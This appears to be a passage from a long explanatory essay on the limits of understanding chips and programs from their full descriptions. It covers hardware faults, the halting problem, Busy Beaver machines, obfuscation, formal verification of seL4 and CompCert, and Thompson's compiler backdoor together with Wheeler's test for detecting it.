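The decline may be less steep than it looks. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* had 320 participants on such projects, so 5% is about 16 people. The organisers changed how they recruited participants in 2024, so comparisons with earlier years are unreliable, and Siemens has an interest in showing that verification is hard. The study also counts projects as failures if they had to repeat manufacture because of timing, power or firmware, not only faulty logic. But even if the true success rate were several times higher,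 most teams would fail to foresee everything that the finished chip did, despite having full access to their own design files.

Engineers caught most of these failures, since they manufactured the chip again before selling it. Their explanation for the failures matters to whether a chip built from documented parts can still have hidden structure. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) warns that a finished product can fail when its parts interact under real conditions, even if each block of the design is correct, the proofs go through and the software starts up in emulation. Often separate teams own those parts, and nobody has written down what each team assumes about the others' work.

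### The Pentium's missing table entries

Some faults get past every check. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed that his new computer was getting divisions slightly wrong. Its processor was an Intel Pentium, which had been on sale for over a year. When a Pentium divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, it gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

The Pentium divided much as a person does long division, working out the answer one digit at a time. At each step it looked up the next digit in a table built into the chip. Five entries that should have held a 2 held a 0. Most divisions never used those entries, and Intel estimated that one random division in nine billion would give a wrong answer. Intel eventually offered to replace the chip for all owners, at a cost of $475 million.

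Every Pentium of that design had the same fault. A perfect comparison of the chip with its netlist would have found no difference, because the zeros were in the netlist too. Someone who checked the table against the mathematics of division could have found them. Ken Shirriff, an engineer who studies old chips, did something close to that in 2024, when he photographed a Pentium's table through a microscope and counted 16 missing entries, 11 of which division never reaches. So in this case the chip could be read, but the people who had its description overlooked the missing entries.

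### Processors that silently miscalculate

In 2021, engineers at Google and Facebook described processor cores, the units that carry out instructions, that occasionally gave a wrong answer while otherwise seeming healthy. Careful reading of the design would not have helped with this problem. In a note on Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021), *Cores that don't count*, the computer scientist Alastair Reid puts the rate at a few of these "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines at both companies. Hochschild and colleagues point out that most software assumes a computer either works or stops, but these cores had passed their manufacturing tests and kept running despite their errors.

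*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) traces missing data at Facebook to one processor core. The core had to raise 1.1 to the power of 53 and round down to a whole number. The answer is 156, but the core gave 0, although it got the 52nd power right. Other software used the result as the size of a file, so it treated the file as empty. The processor reported no error, and such a fault can take engineers months to find.

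An identical core next to it, built from the same files, would have given 156. The fault was in one piece of silicon, and no description of the chip included it. Dixit and colleagues attribute faults of this kind to variation in manufacture, signals that arrive slightly late, and wear, so a core that worked correctly when it left the factory can become faulty later. The team looks for these faults by running a large library of tests across hundreds of thousands of machines.

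Later figures suggest that the problem persists. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a preprint on how computers store data safely, cites an analysis by Meta, Facebook's parent company, in which about one machine in 1,000 was affected. It also gives an expected rate of one silent error every one to two weeks for large AI training runs, which keep thousands of chips busy for weeks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write that microprocessors are "no longer entirely reliable".

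### Neighbouring memory cells and the time an instruction takes

Physical effects can also break rules that programmers take for granted, such as the rule that writing to one place in memory leaves every other place unchanged. Main memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and manufacturers have packed the rows of cells closer and closer together. In 2014 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that repeatedly accessing one row can disturb the charge in the rows beside it enough to turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. They found the effect in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The rows affect each other only because they are physically close, so no logic diagram of the chip shows a connection between them.

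In other cases the chip computes the right answer but leaks information while doing so. When a program reaches a branch, such as "if the customer has the right password", a modern processor often guesses which way it will go and carries on. If the guess was wrong, the processor throws away the results, and the discarded work has no effect under the rules of the instruction set. But that work may have moved data into a small, fast memory called a cache, and data in the cache takes less time to fetch. In January 2018 several groups of researchers announced that a program could use these timing differences to infer data it was not allowed to read.

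Those processors did what their hardware descriptions specified. An instruction set defines the result of each instruction but mostly not how long it takes, so checking a chip against it would not have revealed the leak. The manufacturers' engineers had full documentation of the caches and the guessing, and chips had worked this way for more than 20 years. This is close to Turing's point that people do not see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they learn it.

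### Circuits that nobody drew

Digital designers try to keep physical effects from changing a circuit's output. They treat one range of voltages as 1 and another as 0, and use a clock so that no part of the circuit reads a signal before it has settled. In 1996, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex tested what would happen without these precautions. He took a chip whose connections can be changed by loading a new file, and used a process modelled on evolution to set the connections in a corner of 100 cells.

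He wanted a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 without using a clock. He began with 50 random files, loaded each onto the chip and scored it by how much the output differed between the two tones. He then mixed the best files and made random changes to them for the next round. After a few thousand rounds, he had a circuit that told the tones apart almost perfectly.

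Thompson then tested the cells by holding their outputs constant. For many cells, this made no difference. But the circuit worked worse when he did this to several cells that had no connected path to the output. Those cells must have influenced the others physically, perhaps through the shared power supply. Performance also dropped when he loaded the same file onto a different part of the chip.

Thompson had the complete list of cells and connections, and each cell was a standard part with a data sheet. But some of the organisation that made the circuit work was not in any description. This is the clearest exception to the claim that documented parts can't add up to a whole with hidden structure. Engineers take care to avoid such circuits, since one that depends on the quirks of one corner of one chip is not much use as a product. Thompson and a colleague later worked out part of the mechanism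 by measuring the circuit rather than by reading the file.

Some recent radio chips are also puzzling, because a program chose the shape of their metal. How a radio circuit behaves depends on the exact shape of its metal, and designers usually use familiar shapes whose behaviour they can explain. At the end of 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and its collaborators published a method that starts with the behaviour they want. They trained a neural network to predict how any pattern of small metal squares would respond to radio waves, then used a program to search for a pattern with the right response. The results look like random blots, and Sengupta said people can't really understand them, although they can outperform conventional designs. He also said the method sometimes produces layouts that don't work, which human designers have to correct.

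Here the layout file records every square of metal, and engineers can calculate what the pattern will do from the standard equations of electromagnetism. But they cannot explain why this arrangement works better than another, as they could for a shape they had chosen themselves.

### If chips do only what they should, can they be conscious?

Two researchers have based an argument about consciousness on the idea that chips follow their specifications. In Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), *The case for neurons*, consciousness is "dynamically relevant" if it makes a difference to how a system changes over time, compared with what a theory that leaves consciousness out would predict. They illustrate this with a car. A heavy box in the boot changes how the car corners, so the load is relevant to its motion, while the colour of the seats is not. Their argument runs as follows:

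1. Verification of processors rules out or suppresses any effect that would change their computation.
2. If consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, then some effect does change that system's computation.
3. AI systems run on such processors.
4. Therefore, if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems are not conscious.

In the simplest version, let *c* be the sequence of states that the specification prescribes and *r* the sequence that occurs. Verification after manufacture is supposed to guarantee that *r* = *c*. If consciousness is relevant at the level of the computation, a conscious system would have *r* ≠ *c*. The sequences can't be both equal and different, so the system isn't conscious.

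Kleiner and Ludwig argue that consciousness could not affect the electrons without changing any bits. This step of their argument relies on their definition of a conscious AI, which assumes that whether a system is conscious depends only on its computation. Suppose two runs have identical bits, but consciousness nudges the electrons in the first, while in the second they move exactly as physics without consciousness predicts. If the system is conscious in the first run, it must also be conscious in the second, because the bits are the same. But consciousness made no difference in the second run, which contradicts the assumption that it always does. Anyone who thinks the electrons themselves matter to consciousness can reject the definition, and with it this step.

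Kleiner and Ludwig argue that consciousness is plausibly dynamically relevant, though they don't claim to have shown it. Their reason is that scientists who study consciousness rely on what people report or on signals from their brains, and neither would be evidence if consciousness had no effect on them. *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious* (Kleiner and Ludwig, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, put this more strongly and called the reason for assuming relevance "very good, if not compelling". The theorem also implies that if a chatbot states that it is conscious, its being conscious can't have caused the statement. If it had, consciousness would be dynamically relevant, and by the theorem the chatbot wouldn't be conscious.

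Taken literally, the premise about verification is false. Pentiums divided wrongly, mercurial cores still miscalculate, and memory cells disturb their neighbours, all in hardware that had passed its tests. Kleiner and Ludwig concede that verification is imperfect, but they expect the remaining faults to be mostly random and the effects of consciousness to be systematic. The faults above look more systematic than that. A Pentium got the same division wrong every time, and Facebook's faulty core got one power of 1.1 wrong but not the one before it. Disturbance between memory cells even depends on which program is running, as an effect of consciousness presumably would.

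Still, it is hard to see how consciousness could use any of them. The Pentium's error followed from its netlist, so the chip still carried out a definite computation, though not the one its manual described. Mercurial cores are rare, and the same AI model runs on thousands of healthy ones. If consciousness changed a model's computation, the change should appear wherever the model ran, not just on worn or badly made chips.

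A more serious gap is that Kleiner and Ludwig's theorem requires r = c for everything a processor ever does, and engineers test only a small part of that. If consciousness arose only in very large AI models, a factory test that ran something simpler would not detect its effect on the chip. The best defence is that digital circuits suppress small deviations, though not large ones, whatever their cause. For example, a gate that receives a slightly low voltage for a 1 puts out a full-strength 1. Thompson's circuit lacked that protection, and the theorem would not cover it.

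The premise that consciousness would have to change the computation is also open to question. A reviewer of the paper worried that the theorem would rule out consciousness in brains too, on views that tie consciousness to particular physical states. Kleiner and Ludwig reply that the theorem covers only hardware that people have designed and verified, so it doesn't apply to brains.

Functionalists, who hold that consciousness is a matter of what a system does with information, have a more direct answer. Whether a computer is playing chess greatly affects what its processor does next, but the processor always follows its instruction set, because the chess program is part of what it is executing. If consciousness is a process of that sort, it could affect what a perfectly working chip does just as much.

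## What can the full text of a program fail to tell its reader?

A reader who has a program's complete source code, with a correct comment on every line, may still not know whether the program will ever finish, even if the chip it runs on works exactly as its manual specifies. Running the program answers the question only if it stops. If it is still running after a year, it might stop the next day or never.

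In 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, Turing showed that no general method can settle such questions from the text. Computer scientists call this one the halting problem. The usual modern proof is short:

1. Suppose someone has written a procedure called `halts(p, x)`. It takes the text of any program *p* and any input *x*, and always returns the right answer: "yes" if *p* eventually stops on *x*, and "no" if it doesn't.
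2. Use it to write another program, `contrary(p)`. This runs `halts(p, p)` to find out whether *p* would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is "yes", `contrary` goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "no", it stops at once.
3. Run `contrary` on its own text. If `halts` returns "yes", `contrary` loops forever, so "yes" was wrong. If `halts` returns "no", `contrary` stops, so "no" was wrong.
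4. So `halts` gives a wrong answer about at least one program, which contradicts the first step. No such procedure can exist.

There is nothing odd about giving a program its own text. Many compilers can translate their own source code.

A person can still understand the program that the proof constructs. Suppose another checker never gives a wrong answer but sometimes runs forever without answering. When `contrary` uses this checker on itself, both "yes" and "no" would be wrong, so the checker never answers and `contrary` waits forever. Anyone who follows this argument knows that `contrary` never stops, although the checker can't report it. Every method fails on some program, but a different method may handle that program easily.

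This means that even an ideal reader who follows a fixed method will never reach an answer for some programs.

### From stopping to everything else

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result. Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

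Take a property that the bank from the earlier examples would care about: does a program ever flag an account that is not overdrawn? Suppose a procedure could always answer this. Then choose any program *p* and input *x*, and write a new program *q* that takes an account balance and does two things:

- It runs *p* on *x* and ignores the result.
- It then flags the account, whatever the balance.

If *p* stops on *x*, *q* reaches its second step and flags every account, including those in credit; otherwise it flags nothing. So *q* flags an account wrongly exactly when *p* stops on *x*. No procedure can always tell whether a program will flag an account wrongly, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

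The same argument works for other properties. If a program that never produces any output lacks the property, the second step can be any program that has it. If the silent program has the property, the argument works for the opposite property instead.

Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "balance", or whether a program stops within a million steps, which anyone can find out by running it that long. It also does not rule out a checker that sometimes returns "don't know".

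### Real computers are finite

One objection is that Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *n* bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states. If it receives no input, each state determines the next, so once a state repeats, the computer will go round the same loop forever. After 2ⁿ steps, it must have either stopped or repeated a state. In principle, someone could therefore find out whether any program on a real machine will stop by running it for 2ⁿ steps.

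The objection is correct but of little practical help. One kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits, so it has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. Going through them all at a billion a second would take about 10²⁴⁵⁷ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Even the Atari 2600 games console, with 128 bytes of memory, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible states.

Most programs visit few of their possible states, and a reader can often detect a loop early, for example by running two copies of the program, one at twice the speed of the other, and waiting for both to be in the same state. But a program of only a few lines can treat its kilobyte of memory as one large number and count upwards until the number overflows, visiting every value the memory can hold. A reader who understands how counting works can see that this program will stop, but could never confirm it by watching the program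 run.

Turing's argument also works with a time limit. Suppose a checker could always tell, in far fewer than a trillion steps, whether a program stops within a trillion steps. A program could run that checker on itself and still have enough steps left to do the opposite of what it predicted. The checker would then be wrong about that program, so no checker can always be much faster than running the program. This limit is proven, whereas the squaring program in the first section only has no known shortcut.

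(An ordinary image-recognising network carries out a fixed number of multiplications for each picture, so there is no doubt that it will stop. Other hardness results do apply to networks.)

### Counting the ways through a program

Even if we ignore its memory states, a short program can have too many paths to test them all. A path is one route that a run can take through the program's instructions, and each yes-or-no branch can double the number of paths. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, estimate that typical software has about one such branch in every ten lines, so a program of 1,000 lines would have 100 branches and 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰. Testing one path a second would take about 10¹³ times the age of the universe.

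They put the practical limit at about 300 lines. Such a program has 2³⁰ paths, about a billion rather than the hundred million they give. Testing them all at one path a second would take 34 years. A machine that tests a million paths a second raises the limit by only about 200 lines, because every ten extra lines double the number of paths.

Path counts can make a program look harder to understand than it is. If each of 100 branches checks a different box on a form and sets a separate flag, a reader can understand them one at a time, with 100 short explanations instead of one for each of the 10³⁰ paths. The count matters most when the branches affect each other, for instance when an early one changes a number that a later one tests.

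Path counts can also make a program look safer than it is. A tester who tried one division for each path could easily have missed the Pentium's fault, which affected only a few pairs of numbers.

We can know something about how a system behaves in cases that nobody has tested, although Symons and Horner conclude that we know nothing. Random tests can give a good estimate of how often a program fails on inputs of the kind tested, but they don't show where the remaining faults are. A proof can cover every path at once. Symons and Horner reply that showing a program fits a well-understood model can, in general, take as long as testing every path. That is a fair point about programs in general, but a particular program may still have a quick proof.

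### Thirty characters

A program does not have to be long to be hard to predict. Here is the whole of one:

`1RB1LC 1RC1RB 1RD0LE 1LA1LD ---0LA`

It is a Turing machine, the simple imaginary computer that Turing used in his 1936 proof. The machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The five groups describe the machine's five states, A to E. In each group, the first three characters apply when the head reads a 0 and the last three when it reads a 1. For example, `1RB` means "write 1, move right, switch to state B". The three dashes mean "stop".

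This machine stops after 47,176,870 steps when started in state A on a tape of zeros. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found it in 1989. It was the best entry up to then in the Busy Beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962. The goal is to find the machine that runs longest before stopping, among all those with a given number of states. No procedure can compute the maximum number of steps for every number of states. Such a procedure would solve the halting problem for these machines, because any machine that ran past the maximum would never stop.

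To prove that Marxen and Buntrock's machine held the five-state record, someone had to show that every other five-state machine either stops sooner or runs forever. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove it. An online group, mostly people without academic jobs, finished the proof in 2024 using Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. According to *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), the group had 181,385,789 machines to settle after leaving out those that differ only trivially. They wrote programs called deciders, each of which could settle a large family of machines, and these settled all but 13.

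Each of the 13 machines needed its own proof. One behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps and then falls into a loop. Another machine's text has 30 characters, but its proof is almost 7,000 lines long. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate most of the proof into Lean, another proof checker, in July 2026, and the translation was complete by 25 July.

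### A machine that people understand but can't predict

With six states, nobody knows the record, and one of the obstacles is a machine called Antihydra. Its text has 36 characters. People have worked out exactly what it does, and BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives a short program that does the same:

- Start with the number 8 and a counter at 0.
- If the number is even, add 2 to the counter. If it is odd, subtract 1.
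- Stop if the counter reaches −1.
- Otherwise, add half the number to itself, rounding the half down, and repeat.

The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, and the counter after each is 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11, 10. Antihydra stops only if, at some point, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Nobody has proved that this never happens. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1.

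Antihydra very probably never stops. People have followed its rule for 2³⁸ rounds, or about 275 billion, and the counter is above 137 billion. If each number were equally likely to be odd or even, independently of the others, the chance of the counter ever falling to −1 would be less than one in a number with 28 billion digits. But the rule determines every number, and Blanchard and colleagues point out that bad models treating such numbers as random can predict that a machine will certainly stop when mathematicians have proved that it never does.

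People have Antihydra's complete description, know what each part does and have proved which algorithm it follows, yet they can't say whether it will stop. The squaring program was hard to predict because it needed a trillion steps. But if Antihydra never stops, running it for any number of steps won't show that, and somebody will have to find a proof.

Researchers have kept finding such machines. In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) used a system based on Google's Gemini models to study six-state machines that nobody had proved would stop or run forever. The system simulated each machine, looked for patterns on the tape, and proposed rules that would replace many steps with a single calculation. It then proved the rules in Lean. For 11 machines with no earlier published analysis, this gave an exact and compact description of their behavior from a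 blank tape, but nobody knows whether any of them stops. The team doesn't claim that all the resulting problems are as hard as Antihydra's, and leaves other researchers to judge that.

The system proposed its rules from what happened on the tape, without analysing the machine's text. Reading a program is only one way to discover its algorithm, and other ways are sometimes easier.

At the end of October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 1,303 six-state machines that nobody had yet shown to stop or to run forever. The record-holding machines are known to stop, but only through reasoning, because they run for too long for anyone to check by running them. Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* recalls that the best lower bound was once 10³⁶⁵³⁴. In June 2025 a contributor known as mxdys found a machine that runs for more steps than a tower of 11 million tens, each the exponent of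 the one below, and then another that runs for far longer. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that the numbers involved are physically impossible to write out in standard notation.

Somewhat larger machines can encode famous problems. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that checks the even numbers one by one and stops if it finds an exception. Anyone who could tell from its text whether it stops would settle the conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

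One machine with 748 states searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, they can't prove that it does. Even an ideal reader would need a further assumption to prove it. A reader can still know exactly what the machine is searching for, and most mathematicians are confident that it won't find it.

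### Scrambling a program on purpose

Unlike Antihydra, some programs are made hard to read on purpose, for example to protect a trade secret. Programmers do this with an obfuscator, a tool that rewrites a program so that it does the same job but is hard for people to understand. Everyday obfuscators rename variables, add pointless instructions and rearrange the rest, but a determined reader can often undo much of this. Cryptographers have asked whether an obfuscator could guarantee protection against such a reader.

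In 2001, seven computer scientists studied obfuscators, which scramble a program's text. The strongest guarantee they considered, called a virtual black box, requires that anything a reader can work out in a reasonable time from the scrambled text could also be worked out by someone who could only run the program on inputs of their choice. They proved that no obfuscator can provide this guarantee for every program. The journal version of their paper is *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010).

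In outline, the proof uses two programs and two long random passwords, α and β. Program C outputs β if its input is α, and 0 for any other input. Program D takes a program's text as input, runs that program on α for a limited time, and outputs 1 if the result is β.

Someone who can only run C and D will almost certainly never guess α, so to them C looks just like a program that always outputs 0. But someone who has the text of C, however thoroughly scrambled, can give it to D and get a 1. Like the halting proof, this works because one program can take the text of another as input.

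Barak and colleagues then combine C and D into one program. They also construct programs whose original source code can be quickly recovered from any efficient program that does the same job. Someone who can only run these programs learns almost nothing about their source code, so any published version gives away more than running it does. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Barak and colleagues call the example "somewhat contrived", and the theorem doesn't mean that a reader can unscramble every program.

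They also suggested a weaker aim, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, and both are scrambled, nobody should be able to tell in a reasonable time which scrambled text came from which program. The bank's overdraft rule, for example, could compare the balance with zero or copy the balance's leftmost bit. If both versions had the same length, a reader of the scrambled text could not tell in a reasonable time which one the programmer had written.

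For years, every proposed method rested on some new assumption made up for the purpose, and cryptographers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave a method based on four assumptions that researchers had already studied for other reasons. Each says that a certain kind of problem is hard for any computer:

- solving many linear equations when every answer contains a small random error;
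- solving them when only a few answers contain errors, but those errors can be large;
- telling random bits from the output of a very simple generator, in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits;
- a problem about certain paired algebraic groups, related to the problems behind much of today's encryption.

Nobody has proved these assumptions, though they have survived years of attacks. In 2022 the same three researchers showed that the first one is unnecessary. A large quantum computer would break the assumption about groups, so cryptographers still want a method that avoids it. The current method is also far too slow for ordinary software, so its importance is mainly theoretical.

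Even so, if the assumptions hold, someone can publish every character of a working program and still keep readers from finding out which of several equivalent methods it came from. Cryptographers have combined this kind of obfuscation with other tools to put a secret key inside a public program so that people can use the program but can't extract the key.

However, indistinguishability obfuscation does not always make a program unreadable. An obfuscator with unlimited time could replace each program with the shortest one that does the same job, choosing the first alphabetically if there is a tie. Programs that do the same job would all become the same text, so nobody could tell which one was the original, but that text might be perfectly clear. The definition only requires hiding the differences between equivalent programs, and what they have in common may tell a reader a great deal.

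### Programs that people write to be checked

The halting problem and Rice's theorem concern methods that would have to work for all programs, and obfuscation concerns programs that someone has deliberately scrambled. Most software isn't scrambled, and understanding one program doesn't require a method that works for all of them. A reader can see from the text that a loop going through the bank's accounts one at a time will stop, because each round leaves one fewer account to process. People can also write formal proofs about much larger programs.

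Some programming languages require this kind of evidence. Coq accepts a function only if it can confirm by fixed rules that the function will always finish. It rejects some functions that would have finished, and the programmer then has to rewrite them or supply a proof. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because Coq doesn't have to recognise every function that always finishes as long as it never accepts one that might not.

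Engineers can also limit the number of paths. Symons and Horner report that typical pacemaker software is designed to have very few, because an untested path might disturb a patient's heartbeat. But they add that experimental pacemakers which people can control over the internet have far more.

Even programs that nobody wrote for a reader are often manageable. The deciders settled all but 13 of the 181 million five-state machines, and only about one in 25 million of the six-state machines on the list remains unsettled. These proportions are a poor guide to large programs, since most tiny machines do something simple. Barak and colleagues remark that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs", and programmers who want a large program to stay readable have to work at it.

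## How well do people understand the programs they run?

The kernel of an operating system controls the hardware and keeps programs out of each other's memory, so one mistake in it can affect everything on the computer. In 2009 a team in Sydney finished a proof that a small kernel called seL4 does what its specification requires, but few programs in real use have been checked this closely.

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel has 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly, which is machine instructions in readable form. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. It is 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages. People wrote it by hand, and a proof checker called Isabelle confirmed every step. The whole project took about 25 person-years. In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein attributes about 12 of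 them to the proof of the kernel itself and most of the rest to tools and libraries.

The specification describes what each request to the kernel should achieve, but not how. The theorem is that the specification permits every behaviour the code can produce. The specification can also permit behaviours that the code never produces. For example, it required the kernel to run a program that was ready but didn't specify which one, and the C code chose one by a fixed rule.

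Most of the work went into invariants, which are statements that stay true however long the kernel runs. The team proved each one by showing that it held when the kernel started and that every request preserved it. It therefore holds after any number of requests, including sequences far too long to test. One invariant is that if object *x* contains a reference to object *y*, then *y* contains a reference that leads back to *x*. The kernel relies on this when it deletes an object, because it has to find every remaining reference to that object. The team proved more than 150 invariants. A feature they added later changed less than 5% of the code but broke many of them, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

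Before the proof, testing and everyday use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code. Proving the code correct uncovered another 144, many of them simple typing errors.

### What the proof takes for granted

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the theorem doesn't cover. The proof assumes that the assembly code is correct, that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right state, and that the hardware behaves as its formal model predicts. It also assumes that no other device, such as a network card, writes directly over the kernel's memory. A separate proof shows that programs can't learn each other's secrets, but it doesn't cover information that leaks through timing, the kind of leak that affected processors in 2018.

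At first the team also had to trust the compiler. For some types of processor, they have since used automatic tools to prove that the binary does what the C code specifies.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. In the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code. This is the project's own account, but the contrast is persuasive because the same people wrote both kinds of code.

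The proof gives more certainty than understanding. Klein writes that it was too large for anyone on the team to keep fully in their head, and far too large to check by hand. But a person can read the specification, which is about a third as long as the C code when both are in the same notation. Someone who wants to predict what the kernel will do can therefore study the specification and ignore most of the code.

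### What a specification leaves out

CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof, was tested with Csmith, a tool that researchers at the University of Utah built around 2011 to write random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs this way. seL4 quotes their finding that, after about six years of processor time, CompCert was the only compiler they tested in which Csmith could not find wrong translations.

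Csmith did find faults in the unproved parts of CompCert. In one case, the proof relied on a formal description of a PowerPC processor that left out the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The proof was valid for that description, but CompCert sometimes produced an instruction with a number too large for a real PowerPC, and the next program in the chain rejected it.

The usual objection to formal verification is that a proof is only as good as its specification. Suppose the bank from the earlier examples requires that its program flag only overdrawn accounts. A program that never flags anything meets that specification. The bank can add that the program must flag every overdrawn account, but it still has to decide whether a payment that has not yet cleared counts towards the balance, because no proof can show what the bank wants.

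The objection is right, but the proof is still useful. A shorter specification gives people less to check, and a proof like seL4's rules out whole classes of error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The seL4 developers still run hundreds of tests on every change, partly to find out whether the specification matches what they meant. In 2017 a team at the University of Washington looked for bugs in three networked systems that came with proofs. They found 16, mostly where verified code interacted with something unverified, but none in the communication protocols that the proofs covered.

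AI models have begun to change how much work it takes to prove a program correct. The proof for seL4 needed about 23 lines for every line of C, and so few programs have a proof because writing one takes so much work. In 2025 a set of 189 tasks called Verina tested whether language models could write a program, its specification and the proof that connects them. The best models wrote correct code for most tasks and a sound and complete specification for about half, but completed the proof for fewer than one task in 20 at the first attempt. Claude had an easier job in 2026 with the proof about five-state Turing machines, which already existed and only needed translating.

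A proof checker makes it safe to accept a proof from an unreliable author, because it rejects any step that doesn't follow. In December 2025, Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used this point to argue that AI would make formal verification common. He expected the difficulty to move to writing specifications. If a model writes the specification too, someone still has to read it, because the checker would accept one like "flags only overdrawn accounts", which a program that flags nothing would satisfy.

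### A compiler that hides its own changes

Most people who inspect a program read its source code, while the computer runs the binary. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how the two could differ without leaving any trace in the source. In outline, his argument goes like this:

1. Change a compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password to the binary.
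2. Change it again so that it also recognises its own source code, and adds both changes to any new copy of itself.
3. Compile this compiler, install the binary, and delete both changes from the source.

From then on, anyone can read the source of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. But when they compile the clean compiler source with the installed compiler, the new binary contains both changes. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

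David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published a way to detect this in 2005 and developed it further in a 2009 dissertation. Call the suspect compiler binary *A* and its public source *s*. The test needs a second compiler, *T*, from an independent source:

1. Compile *s* with *T*, and call the result *B*. The bytes of *B* will differ from those of *A*, because *T* translates in its own way. But if *A* is honest, *A* and *B* do the same job, since both came from *s*.
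2. Compile *s* again, once with *A* and once with *B*.
3. Compare the two results byte by byte.

Two compilers that do the same job should turn the same source into the same bytes. If *A* contains Thompson's changes, its result will contain them, and the result from *B* will not. *T* may be slow or have bugs, as long as it translates *s* correctly and doesn't contain the same hidden changes. Wheeler's test shows only that the binary matches the source. If the secret password is in the source, both results will contain it.

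The test works only if a compiler produces identical bytes every time, and with ordinary software it often doesn't. A build may record the date, the name of a folder, or the order in which the disk listed some files. Developers therefore try to make builds reproducible, so that anyone can compile the published source and check that they get the published binary. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from Nixpkgs, a large collection of open-source software, using snapshots from 2017 to 2023. Between 69% and 91% were identical to the last bit, depending on the snapshot, and the share tended to rise over time. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has reported more than 90% for several years. An outsider can therefore confirm that the binary matches the source for most of these packages, but not for a substantial minority.

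### Forty million lines

The Linux kernel, which runs on most web servers and every Android phone, passed 40 million lines early in 2025, counting comments and blank lines. More than half of it consists of drivers, each of which operates a particular device, so any one computer uses only a small part. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need more than five working years to finish, and Linux developers would make several hundred thousand more changes in that time.

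Nobody is likely to prove Linux correct, as the Sydney team did with seL4. Klein estimates that the seL4 proof cost a little under $350 per line of code. At that rate, a proof for 40 million lines would cost about $14 billion, or more if the cost grew faster than the size. He thought that proving the full correctness of systems with millions of lines was infeasible at the time. However, he expected ordinary applications to be easier per line than a small kernel, because a kernel's parts depend on each other unusually closely.

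Klein proposes leaving most of a large system unread. His example is a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks, one secret and one top secret, and must never let information pass between them. A copy of Linux handles the connection to whichever network is in use. When the user switches, a small program called the router manager shuts that copy down, wipes everything it could access, and starts a fresh copy connected only to the other network. Each copy of Linux has about a million lines, and Klein assumes that it is malicious, but it can't pass information between the networks because it never has access to both. Reviewers need to understand only seL4, the way the parts connect, and the 2,000 lines of the router manager. When Klein wrote, his team had built the system but not finished the proof.

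This works for only some properties of a system. For example, it can show that two networks stay separate even if nobody knows what Linux is doing between them, but it can't show that Linux delivers the right web page.

### What the programmers know

For the rest, people have to read the code, and this takes up much of a programmer's day. A 2018 study by Xin Xia and colleagues recorded what 78 professional developers did on their computers over 3,148 working hours. The developers spent about 58% of their time trying to understand programs and only about 5% editing them. Senior developers spent a smaller share on comprehension than junior ones. The tracking software recorded only clicks, keystrokes and open windows, so the researchers had to infer when someone was thinking about the code. Even if the true share is much lower, these developers spent far more time trying to understand code than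 editing it.

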